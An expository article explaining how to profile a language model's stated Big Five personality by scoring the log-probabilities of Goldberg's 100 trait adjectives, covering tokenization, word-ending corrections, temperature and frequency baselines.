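# Measuring Big Five personality traits in language models through the log-probabilities of trait adjectives

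## The Big Five, trait adjectives and a language model's probabilities

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Researchers can use those probabilities to measure how a model describes its own character. They write an unfinished self-description, such as "I am a very ___ assistant", and record the probability of "kind", "careless", "anxious" and about a hundred other trait adjectives (words for a person's lasting character). Each adjective marks the high or low end, or pole, of one of the Big Five, the broad dimensions personality psychologists use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. After correcting for how common each word is, the researchers score each trait by subtracting the average for its low-pole words from the average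 for its high-pole words. Repeating this with many differently worded prompts gives a mean and a spread for each of the five scores. Together, the scores form a profile of the model's stated disposition, meaning the character it describes itself as having, which may or may not match how it behaves.

### From the dictionary to five factors

Psychologists began using adjectives to study personality because of the lexical hypothesis, which Lewis Goldberg credits to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton in his 1993 historical article, *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*. According to the hypothesis, the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with one another will end up as single words in some or all of the world's languages. People who live together need to tell each other who keeps a promise and who loses their temper, so they coin words for such differences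 and keep using the ones that prove useful.

Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, add a practical reason to use single words. Nobody can list every sentence that might describe a person, but a dictionary is finite, so a researcher can argue that a sample of its adjectives represents the whole. They also caution that trait words describe how people appear but don't explain why. Likewise, if a model's most probable self-description is "calm", the word doesn't explain what causes that result.

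Researchers took about half a century to derive the Big Five from the words in a dictionary. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes this history in detail. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed almost 18,000 terms from an unabridged English dictionary that distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. About 4,500 of these described lasting traits, while many others described temporary states ("afraid") or judgements ("worthy"). Raymond Cattell then reduced the 4,500 to 35 variables, mainly because the statistical methods of the 1940s could not handle more.

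The statistics in question were factor analysis. Several hundred people rate how well each adjective describes them, or someone they know, and the analyst computes how strongly each pair of adjectives correlates across people. People who call themselves talkative tend to call themselves energetic too, while neither rating says much about whether they are careless. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would produce this pattern of correlations. With five of them, it approximates each person's rating on each adjective as

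rating ≈ (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + (loading 5 × factor 5)

where the factors are the person's positions on the five dimensions and the loadings belong to the adjective. A word with a large positive loading on one factor and loadings near zero on the others is a clean marker of that factor's high pole. A large negative loading makes it a marker of the low pole.

Cattell believed he had found at least a dozen factors, but other researchers who reanalysed his variables kept finding five. The most influential were Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, who found the five in eight samples in 1961. Warren Norman suspected that the five came from Cattell's choice of 35 variables and not from the language, so he assembled a far larger pool of trait words, expecting to find more dimensions. Goldberg later had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, grouped the words into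 Norman's categories of meaning, and got the same five factors. They barely changed when he allowed for more than five.

Goldberg named the five factors the "Big Five" in 1981. John and colleagues explain that "big" means each factor is broad, summarizing many narrower characteristics. The summary is also coarse. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) reran a well-known analysis of 435 familiar adjectives and found that the five factors accounted for 22.4% of the variance in people's ratings.

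| Trait | What it covers | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imagination, curiosity, interest in ideas and art | imaginative, artistic | uninquisitive, shallow |
| Conscientiousness | order, thoroughness, reliability | organized, thorough | careless, negligent |
| Extraversion | sociability, assertiveness, energy | talkative, energetic | shy, reserved |
| Agreeableness | warmth, trust, consideration for others | kind, cooperative | rude, selfish |
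| Neuroticism | proneness to worry, moodiness and irritation | anxious, moody | relaxed, imperturbable |

Psychologists often reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability. They disagree more about what to call openness. Early researchers called it Culture, Goldberg prefers Intellect, and others say Openness to Experience. Goldberg called the disagreement "somewhat of a scientific embarrassment". It matters for measuring chatbots because Goldberg's adjectives for this trait include "bright" and "unintelligent", so a model whose output describes it as clever will score as open, whether or not that output suggests any curiosity.

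*Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality* (Saucier, 2007) shows that whether an analysis finds the Big Five depends on which words it includes. Several studies included many words for moods or highly evaluative words such as "good" and "bad", and none of them found the Big Five when they extracted five factors. The Big Five appears most reliably in Germanic and Slavic languages, while a six-factor version, which adds honesty and humility, appears in a wider range of languages. Solutions with one or two factors are more robust still, and the single factor contrasts desirable qualities with undesirable ones. The Big Five is best treated as a convention with good evidence behind it for ordinary English trait adjectives, which are the words this method uses.

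### Goldberg's hundred adjectives

In 1992 Goldberg published a list of 100 single adjectives as standard markers of the five factors. He had noticed that the exact positions of the factors shifted a little with each sample and selection of words. He compared this to early mapmaking, in which cartographers had to settle on one set of axes for the globe, though any set would work. According to John and colleagues, he kept only adjectives that uniquely defined a factor. Test takers rate themselves on each adjective using a nine-point scale.

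Each trait has twenty words. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) applied the list to language models in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, where they print it by trait and pole. Four of the traits have ten words at each pole. Neuroticism has fourteen at the high pole (including "fretful", "touchy" and "self-pitying") and only six at the low pole (including "unenvious" and "unexcitable"), which suggests that English has few plain words for not being upset.

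The list suits a language model, which predicts words, because every item is a single word. A researcher can put "courageous" into a gap in a sentence, whereas a questionnaire item such as "Perseveres until the task is finished" would need a good deal of rephrasing to fit. If Saucier and Goldberg are right that a single term works as a compressed sentence, with "courageous" standing for "I am typically courageous", then using single words loses little meaning. Each marker belongs to one trait, so the researcher can sort the words into five groups without estimating any loadings from the model.

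People answer single adjectives less consistently than phrases, however, because a bare word can have several meanings and its flattering or unflattering tone is more noticeable. John and colleagues say this is why the Big Five Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, expands "original" into "Is original, comes up with new ideas". Goldberg's list contains "cold", "deep", "simple" and "neat", which all have other common uses. In a prompt, the surrounding sentence has to make the intended meaning clear.

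The vocabulary is also decades old. Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don’t Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, asked 317 students for words they would use to describe people high or low on each trait, and kept 671 of them. They compared these with 405 clear markers from Goldberg's earlier pool of 1,710 adjectives and found an overlap of 19.75%, with neuroticism and agreeableness lowest at about 15%. The old words are still useful. When Karl and Fischer scored the students' written self-descriptions with each list, both sets of scores tracked the students' questionnaire results in much the same pattern across traits, though the new list tracked them somewhat more closely. Dated words may also matter less for a language model, because its training data includes a great deal of text from before these students were born. Still, Goldberg's list reflects the vocabulary of psychologists,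 and a newer list could change the model's profile.

### Tokens, probabilities and logarithms

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. In Cutler and Condon's example, the model they used receives "condescending" as two tokens, "condesc" and "ending". A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens of thousands or more.

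A language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next, given the tokens so far, and these probabilities add up to one. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. For measurement, the researcher supplies the continuation, for instance "kind", and reads off the probability that the model gives it, without generating any text. Most current chat models use only the text to the left, so in the example sentence the probability at the gap depends on "I am a very" and not on the "assistant" that comes after.

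A log-probability is the natural logarithm of such a probability. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative log-probabilities. For example, 0.5 becomes about −0.7, 0.01 becomes −4.6, and 0.0001 becomes −9.2. Logarithms make very small numbers easier to work with, and they turn multiplication into addition, which helps when a word consists of several tokens. They also turn ratios into differences. If a model gives "helpful" a probability of 0.2 and "rude" a probability of 0.0002 after the same words, the log-probabilities are −1.6 and −8.5. The difference of 6.9 is the logarithm of 1,000, because "helpful" is 1,000 times as likely as "rude".

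Who the "I" in this self-description refers to depends on the model's training. Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection of books, websites and code. It continues "I am a very" as some writer in that collection might have done, so the "I" could be anyone. Developers then usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses to produce an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant. Its "I" refers much more plausibly to that assistant. Many developers release both versions, so researchers can compare the probabilities each assigns to the same adjectives.

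### Giving a questionnaire to a model

Most research on personality in language models uses questionnaires. One such questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, consists of 44 short phrases. A person rates their agreement with each phrase from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The score for a trait is the average rating across its items, after reversing the ratings for items that describe the low end of the trait.

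Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave this inventory and a longer one of 300 items to 18 models. Each prompt began with an instruction to respond in keeping with one of 50 short biographies, which included details such as a fondness for mushroom ravioli or a job in an animal shelter. The rest of the prompt consisted of a phrase introducing the item, the item itself ("I see myself as someone who is talkative") and the answer scale, numbered 1 to 5 or lettered A to E. Each item went into a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. By recombining biographies and wordings, the researchers administered each test 1,250 times per model.

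This questionnaire study also used log-probabilities instead of letting the models write their answers. It compared the log-probabilities of the five answer options, such as "1" or "5", and took the most likely option as the response. The prompt contains the trait word, such as "talkative", and the model outputs a position on a scale, whereas with adjective log-probabilities the trait word is itself the output and there is no scale.

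Using the probabilities of adjectives instead of ratings on an agreement scale removes one source of error and introduces another. On an agreement scale, some respondents lean towards "agree" whatever the item says. Among 829 students, John and colleagues found this tendency in all three questionnaires they compared, most strongly in the one with single adjectives and a nine-step scale. A model that favours "4" over "2" regardless of content would give similarly distorted answers. Adjective probabilities avoid this bias because the model isn't asked to agree with anything. But adjectives differ enormously in how often people write them, whereas the five answer options are the same for every item. "Kind" will usually be more probable than "imperturbable" in a sentence about anyone, so the raw probabilities mean little until the researcher accounts for word frequency.

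On rating scales, a model can give the top rating to "kind", "organized" and every other flattering item, because each is rated separately. By contrast, an adjective's probability of filling a gap in a sentence can rise only if the probability of other words falls, so it is always relative to the alternatives. Log-probabilities also make finer distinctions. If a model answers "5" to two items, the researcher cannot tell which fits better, whereas two log-probabilities are almost never equal.

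Most research using trait adjectives in fill-in-the-blank sentences has not aimed to describe the model itself. Cutler and Condon used sentences beginning "Those close to me say I have a", followed by two blanks, then a trait adjective and the word "personality". They compared the model's internal vectors at the blanks to see which adjectives resemble one another, and did not use word probabilities. Suh and colleagues did use log-probabilities, for all 100 of Goldberg's markers, but their prompt contained a personal story and asked for one adjective describing its writer. To profile the model, a researcher can score words the same way but change the person described from the story's writer to "I".

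## Computing the log-probability of one adjective

To score an adjective, a researcher writes a prompt that ends where an adjective must come next, appends the adjective, and runs the model once on the whole text to get the probabilities of the adjective's tokens. The researcher repeats this with the same prompt for each of the 100 adjectives in Goldberg's list.

The words before the gap should make anything other than an adjective unlikely to come next. "I am a very" is a better ending than "I am", which can also be followed by "not", "going" or "a". Suh and colleagues ended their prompt with an opening quotation mark to steer the model towards a single adjective.

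### Adding up the tokens

If the adjective is a single token, its log-probability is the one value at that position. If it consists of several tokens, the researcher adds their log-probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

log P(adjective | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … + log P(token n | prompt, tokens 1 to n − 1)

The vertical bar means "given". Suh and colleagues illustrate the rule with "sophisticated", which the tokenizer (the splitting software) of Meta's Llama 3 models breaks into "s", "oph", "istic" and "ated". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

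| Token | Text before it | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | the prompt | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| oph | the prompt, then "s" | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| istic | the prompt, then "soph" | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| ated | the prompt, then "sophistic" | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The sum is −4.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.009. Recording only the first token would give −3.91, but that is the log-probability of "s", which can begin many other words.

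Some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) does this to compare prompts and responses of different lengths. The average is misleading for single adjectives. In the example, the average for "sophisticated" is −1.18, which would correspond to a probability of 0.31. A one-token adjective with a probability of 0.05 has a log-probability of −3.00, so it would rank below "sophisticated" even though the model is more than five times as likely to produce it. The average favours long words because their last tokens are easy to predict from the first ones.

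The plain sum is therefore the better choice for single words. It gives low scores to rare words that the tokenizer breaks into many pieces, but subtracting a baseline for the same word removes much of that effect. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, also used sums, to score whole replies to users' questions. When they repeated the analysis with per-token averages, some correlations changed in size but their main comparison came out the same way. Their texts were far longer than an adjective, so this is only weak evidence about single words.

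### Where the word begins and ends

Most current tokenizers attach a space to the front of the word that follows it, so "kind" with a leading space and "kind" without one are different tokens with different probabilities. The prompt should therefore end without a space, and the space should go with the adjective. If the prompt ends in a space, the resulting token sequence is one that ordinary text seldom produces, and the probabilities become unreliable. An adjective after an opening quotation mark has no leading space, so a tokenizer may split it into more tokens than it would mid-sentence.

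A less obvious problem is that the sum rule doesn't require the word to end after its last token. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, processes "matron" as two tokens, "mat" and "ron", so the sum rule can never make "matron" more probable than "mat", even though "matron" makes more sense here. The score for "mat" covers every word that starts with that token. Word probabilities can therefore add up to more than one. If a model gave "mat" a probability of 1 and then "ron" a probability of 1, both "mat" and "matron" would have a probability of 1.

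Several of Goldberg's adjectives are open to this. "Kind" can continue as "kind-hearted", and "cold" as "cold-blooded". Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction, which in logarithms is

log P(word | prompt) = sum of token log-probabilities + log E − log S

where E is the probability, once the adjective is in place, that the next token starts a new word or ends the text, and S is the same probability just before the adjective. Both come from the run the researcher has already made. S is identical for every adjective in a given prompt, so it drops out when the researcher compares two adjectives. E does not, and it lowers the score of words that often turn into longer ones.

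To compute E, the researcher has to decide what ends a word. Punctuation other than a hyphen should count, since a full stop is a likely continuation of "I am very kind". Oh and Schuler expect the correction to make the most difference where punctuation is likely to follow, as it is in a one-adjective description. When Pimentel and Meister recomputed two earlier analyses with the correction, one of reading times and one of word lengths, the measured quantities shifted by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions did not change.

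The correction doesn't help with "I am kind of tired", because "of" starts a new word. The researcher can exclude that reading by adding the log-probability of a full stop or closing quotation mark after the adjective. This also excludes "kind and patient", so the result is the probability that the adjective is the entire description. Suh and colleagues added up only the adjective's tokens. Either rule is defensible if the researcher applies it to every adjective and reports it.

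### Chat templates and temperature

An instruction-tuned model receives a conversation as one text, formatted with a chat template that uses special markers to show where each turn begins. Researchers can put a question in the user's turn ("Which adjective describes you best?"), open the assistant's turn, and score each adjective as the first word of the reply. Or they can write the start of the reply, such as "I am a very", and score what follows. They can also leave out the template and use the model as a plain text predictor, but then "I" might not refer to the assistant.

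The first position of a reply is an awkward place to measure, because instruction-tuned models tend to put nearly all the probability on one opening. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports first-token probabilities for Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned version gave the most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 0.0000003, or −0.005 and −14.9 as log-probabilities. The base model spread its probability much more evenly. If a question about character has a similar effect, one adjective will get almost all the probability. The differences among the other 99 will still be measurable, but they will be differences between words the model would almost never write.

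Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less predictable. The model first computes a raw score for each token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature, T, before converting them into probabilities. A low temperature favours the likeliest tokens even more, and a high one evens out the probabilities. Suh and colleagues show in an appendix that a researcher who has recorded the log-probabilities at one temperature, T₀, can calculate them for any other without running the model again:

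log P(w at T) = −log Σᵢ exp[(log P(wᵢ at T₀) − log P(w at T₀)) × T₀/T]

Here w is the token of interest and the sum runs over every token wᵢ in the vocabulary. The formula works because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their raw scores divided by the temperature. Multiplying by T₀/T converts that difference from the old temperature to the new one, and the sum makes the new probabilities add up to one. For example, if "helpful" and "rude" are each a single token and "helpful" is 1,000 times as likely as "rude" at a temperature of 1, it is about 32 times as likely at a temperature of 2 and a million times as likely at 0.5.

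Changing the temperature thus stretches or shrinks the gaps between the log-probabilities of one-token adjectives without changing their order. For words with several tokens, the researcher applies the formula to each token and adds the results. Each position has its own sum over the vocabulary, so a long word can rank below a short one at one temperature and above it at another. Scores computed at different temperatures are not comparable. Suh and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for their main results, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

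### Whom the sentence describes

The score describes whoever the prompt's grammatical subject refers to. When "I am a very" appears in the assistant's turn, "I" is the assistant, so the prompt elicits the assistant's description of itself. This is the most direct way to get a stated disposition. In the user's turn, the same words describe the user, and in a base model they could describe anyone.

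In the assistant's turn, the "you" in "You are a very" refers to the user, so scoring adjectives there measures how the model describes (or flatters) the user. To make the sentence describe the model, the researcher has to put it in the user's turn. The score is then the probability that a user would say this to the assistant, which is closer to a reputation than to a self-description.

The phrase "The assistant is very" avoids the first person, and so avoids stock openings such as "I am an AI". But "assistant" is also a job title. Unless the prompt makes clear that the assistant is an AI, some of the probability of "organized" and "efficient" will come from what people have written about office staff.

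Suh and colleagues used prompts like "The author of this story is", which are about someone other than the model. None of their numbers therefore describes a model's own personality, even though the calculation is the same.

Even in the assistant's turn, "I" can refer to different personas. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats the assistant as a model's default persona, from which it can drift. An instruction to play a role can move it further. The prompt in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert psychometrician and then has it rate its own usual behaviour, so some of the ratings may describe a psychometrician. For an adjective profile, it is safer to give the model no role, or to vary the role deliberately and report the results for each version separately.

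### Probabilities or written answers

A simpler way to find out which adjectives a model applies to itself is to ask it for some. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) asked models to describe their current state in exactly five adjectives. Without any preparation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote "responsive", "analytical", "focused", "neutral" and "functional". The question was about a passing state rather than lasting character, but the answer illustrates a general difficulty: none of the five words is on Goldberg's list, so someone has to decide which trait, if any, a word like "functional" belongs to. *The Assistant Axis* had to sort base models' completions of sentences about the speaker in the same way. Its instructions put "honest" under conscientiousness and "happy" under extraversion, which other researchers might dispute.

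With log-probabilities, the researcher chooses the adjectives in advance and gets a number for each one, including those the model would hardly ever write. Counting adjectives in written answers works poorly for rare ones, because an adjective with a probability of 0.0001 appears about once in 10,000 replies.

Ratings also give a number for every trait. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* had models place themselves between two opposed traits on a scale from 0 to 100. Its instructions tell the model not to favour multiples of 5 and 10, a habit that makes the scale much coarser in practice. A rating also requires the model to turn a description into a number, which can introduce errors.

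Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how much such extra steps matter. To test a model's grammar, one can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Across six models and several tasks of this kind, reading the probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question is not good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. They tried only three styles of question, gave no worked examples in the prompts, and did not include the chat models of the time.

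*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to three families of 7-billion-parameter models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The models had to prefer a plausible sentence ("The nanny tutored the boy") to an implausible one ("The boy tutored the nanny"). All six models scored well above chance when measured by summed log-probabilities. When asked directly, two of the three families scored at chance whatever the wording. However, on pairs like the nanny and the boy, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral scored 84% with the best question and only 73% with log-probabilities.

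Both studies support the adjective method up to a point. They used tasks with right answers, so they could check which method was more accurate, but a self-description such as "I am a very kind" has no right answer. The narrower conclusion that carries over is that reading the probability measures how likely a model is to describe itself as kind more directly than asking for a rating does. It doesn't follow that the probability is a better guide to how kind the model is.

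The choice of method can change the profile a lot. Song and colleagues ranked the Big Five traits for eight models, first by the models' questionnaire ratings and then by the probabilities the models gave to prewritten replies that human raters had linked to each trait. The average rank correlation between the two methods was 0.26 for a 44-item questionnaire and 0.11 for a 10-item one, compared with 0.77 between the two questionnaires. Each model's correlation is imprecise because it is based on only five traits. The replies also answered everyday questions rather than describing the models themselves, so the gap reflects a difference in subject matter as well as in method.

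### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The main objection to probability readings comes from multiple-choice tests. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave opinion questions to six instruction-tuned models and checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option each model chose in its full written reply. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Many replies began with a phrase such as "Sure" and others were refusals, so the first-token probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" had little to do with the eventual answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when researchers altered the questions, except in one model whose first tokens mostly matched its written answers.

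An adjective prompt can fail in the same way. A chat model asked for one word about itself might begin with "As an AI", and every adjective would then get a tiny probability at that position. The researcher can get past this preamble by writing the start of the reply, but the scores then come from a sentence that the model might never have begun. Wang and colleagues tested only first tokens and call for similar comparisons of methods that score whole answers, as the adjective method does.

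Two checks show how serious the problem is for a given prompt. The first is to add up the probabilities of all the adjectives on the list, scoring the word endings so that no word counts twice. A total of 0.6 means the list covers most of what the model would write there, while a total of 0.0001 means the profile rests on very unlikely continuations. The second is to let the model write freely and compare its output with the listed options. Song and colleagues sampled ten replies to each question and ranked them by log-probability together with their five ready-made replies. The best ready-made reply had a median rank of fourth out of fifteen, so the models could plausibly have produced at least some of the ready-made replies.

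### What access the method needs

The full method requires the log-probability of any token the researcher chooses, at any position. Researchers can compute this for any model whose weights they can download and run, which is why Suh and colleagues and Song and colleagues used downloadable models. Companies that offer their models only through an interface decide which log-probabilities to provide. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

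OpenAI's interface now offers narrower access, which depends on the model. A researcher can request log-probabilities for the tokens the model has just written and, in some cases, for up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. According to users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 return log-probabilities when reasoning is switched off, though requests for more than one alternative often failed with a server error. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before answering, also returned them in a test described in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another post on that forum.

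A list of 20 alternatives is not enough for a profile. It may include "helpful" and "curious", but it will almost never include "imperturbable" and will lack most low-pole words. Leaving out the missing words would bias the scores towards adjectives the model already rates as likely. For adjectives with several tokens, the list gives only the first token, unless the interface also lets the researcher supply that token and continue from it. The researcher also can't use the temperature formula, because it needs the whole vocabulary.

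Log-probabilities can also be unavailable for models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's error message for these models reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. Reasoning can't always be switched off, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists settings from "low" to "max" but no "none".

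Even with full access, it is unclear which probability to read from a reasoning model, because the model writes out its reasoning before answering and the probability of each adjective depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so I'll say helpful", then "helpful" will have a probability close to 1 and the other adjectives will have almost none. The model's overall probability for an adjective is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. A researcher can estimate this by sampling the reasoning many times, reading the adjective's probability after each sample, and averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead can give a very different result. If "kind" has a probability of 0.9 after one sample and 0.0001 after another, the average is 0.45 and its logarithm is −0.8, whereas averaging the two logarithms gives −4.7.

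With a downloadable model, it takes less compute to insert an empty reasoning section and score the adjectives straight after it. The simple calculation then works again, but it measures the model in a mode that its users may rarely see.

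## Correcting for how common each word is

An adjective's raw log-probability depends heavily on the word itself, regardless of whom the sentence describes. Suh and colleagues scored Goldberg's 100 adjectives after each of 208 short stories, using the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The mean log-probability was −5.7 for "introverted", the most likely adjective, and −20.0 for "unenvious", the least likely, so "introverted" was typically about 1.6 million times as likely as "unenvious". GPT-4 had been instructed to write some of the stories in the voice of an introvert and others in the voice of an extravert, so "introverted" was the wrong word for many of the storytellers.

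Models favour common words in other tasks too. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 equally frequent topics, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". GPT-3 tended to choose a topic more often if its name was more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

This matters because the two poles of each trait don't have the same share of rare words. Twenty of Goldberg's adjectives begin with "un-", and all of them except "unrestrained" mark a low pole. Seven describe low openness, including "uninquisitive" and "unreflective", and four describe low agreeableness, including "uncharitable". Subtracting the low pole from the high pole without any correction will therefore make almost any subject look open and agreeable, whether it is a nurse or a prison guard. It will probably make subjects look neurotic as well, because four of the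 six words for calm people begin with "un-" and a fifth is "imperturbable". Favourable words may also be more likely for reasons other than frequency, which is a separate problem.

### Subtracting each word's average

Suh and colleagues removed the effect of frequency by centring, which means subtracting each adjective's own average:

centred score = log P(adjective | story) − average of log P(adjective | story) over all stories

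"Unenvious" is improbable after every story, but less so after some than others, and the centred score keeps only that difference. Suh and colleagues could still use the centred scores to identify which end of each trait GPT-4's instructions had specified, with an average accuracy of about 79% across the five traits.

Applying the same operation to one model's descriptions of itself removes the model's trait profile, because the prompts vary but the person described is always the model. Suppose three prompts give "kind" log-probabilities of −3, −4 and −5. Their average is −4, so the centred scores are 1, 0 and −1, which average to zero. A second model with much lower log-probabilities for "kind", at −9, −10 and −11, gets the same centred scores. Every adjective averages zero over the prompts after centring, and so does every trait, whatever the model is like. The centred scores still show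 which prompts raise or lower the model's score on a trait.

Centring over prompts is an easy mistake to make here, because it is good practice elsewhere. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) subtracts each possible answer's average over a batch of inputs, and this beat earlier corrections when results were averaged over 13 classification tasks. If a model labels nearly every film review as positive, whatever its content, the excess is probably bias and should be removed. But if a model describes itself as kind in nearly every prompt, that may be its stated disposition, which centring would remove.

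Measuring a single model therefore requires a baseline from outside its self-descriptions. One option is to have the same model score the same adjectives in sentences about a few hundred other people, real or invented, and subtract each adjective's average score for those people from its score for "I". The resulting profile shows how the model's description of itself differs from its descriptions of other people.

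### Subtracting a neutral prompt

A single neutral sentence is a baseline that takes less computation. The idea comes from research on multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a language model will put much more probability on "bathtub", which isn't among the options. Different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed total of probability, and rare wordings get less of it. "Uncharitable" competes in the same way with "mean" and "stingy", neither of which is on Goldberg's list.

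Holtzman and colleagues measure how much the question raises the probability of each answer. For adjectives, this becomes

corrected score = log P(adjective | prompt) − log P(adjective | neutral prompt)

The formula is a version of pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two things go together. The score is zero if the prompt doesn't change the word's probability and positive if the prompt raises it. In the textbook definition, the second term is the word's probability with no context. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of this probability "vary wildly", partly because developers don't train models to predict isolated fragments. The researchers instead used a short string suited to the task, usually the end of the prompt, such as "because" for questions about causes. An equivalent for "I am a very" would be "She is a very", which keeps the grammar and changes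 the person.

Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, this correction had the best accuracy or tied for best on between 62.5% and 86.7% of the test sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on another set from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that many right answers in the second set are stock phrases. These are likely even without the question, so the correction lowers their scores.

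Self-descriptions also have stock phrases, and "helpful" is probably one for an AI assistant. If the neutral prompt is "The assistant is a very", "helpful" will be likely there as well, and subtracting the baseline will remove much of what the researcher wanted to measure. If the baseline is too different from the main prompt, subtracting it removes too little. For example, if the neutral prompt is an ordinary sentence from a novel and the main prompt is a chat reply, the difference between them includes everything that distinguishes chat replies from novels. The safest choice is to keep the same template, turn and sentence, and change only the person described.

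The correction also gives full weight to words the model would almost never write. Suppose "imperturbable" has a probability of one in ten million in the neutral prompt and one in a million after "I am a very". Its log-probability rises by 2.3, the same increase "helpful" would get by going from 3% to 30%. A slightly more formal prompt could make "imperturbable" that much more likely even if the character described were the same.

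Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, tested how much the choice of baseline matters, though with whole replies to users' prompts instead of adjectives. They corrected each reply's score using either its probability after an empty prompt or its average probability after ten unrelated prompts, then averaged the corrected scores for each of 26 models over 9,691 replies. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.69, so changing the baseline reordered some of the models. A profile based on 100 adjectives averages over far less data and could well be more sensitive to the choice of baseline.

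### Subtracting a frequency count

A researcher could also skip the neutral prompt, look up how often each adjective occurs in a large collection of text, and subtract the logarithm of that frequency. Linguists do something similar when they use a model's probabilities to predict how natural people will find a sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which P_u is the probability the sentence would have if each word appeared independently at its ordinary frequency:

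score = (log P(sentence) − log P_u(sentence)) / length of the sentence

It also reports that a formula correcting only for length works better for some models. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) looked into why full subtraction can fail in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* They multiplied the frequency term by an adjustable weight and chose the weight that made the scores best match people's ratings of 1,450 sentences. The best weight was always below 1, the weight the usual formula uses, so subtracting the whole term gives rare words too much credit. The best weight also fell as models got larger, because larger models are better at predicting rare words from context.

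Correcting with a frequency count would therefore probably make adjectives such as "unenvious" and "uncharitable" look like more likely self-descriptions than they are. The size of the error would vary between models, making them harder to compare. Correcting with the word's probability in a neutral sentence should produce a smaller error, since the model predicts the word from similar context both times, but giving the correction a weight of 1 is an assumption there too.

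### Content-free templates

Long prompt templates with instructions and worked examples can themselves bias a model towards certain words. Zhao and colleagues estimated this bias by replacing the input text with a meaningless string. They showed GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review, then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". It gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased model would have given 50%. They then divided each answer's probability by its average probability when the input was "N/A", an empty string or a placeholder for a missing word. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

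In logarithms, this is the same as the neutral-prompt formula, with "N/A" in place of the person and the rest of the template unchanged. This makes it a good way to remove the effect of the instructions.

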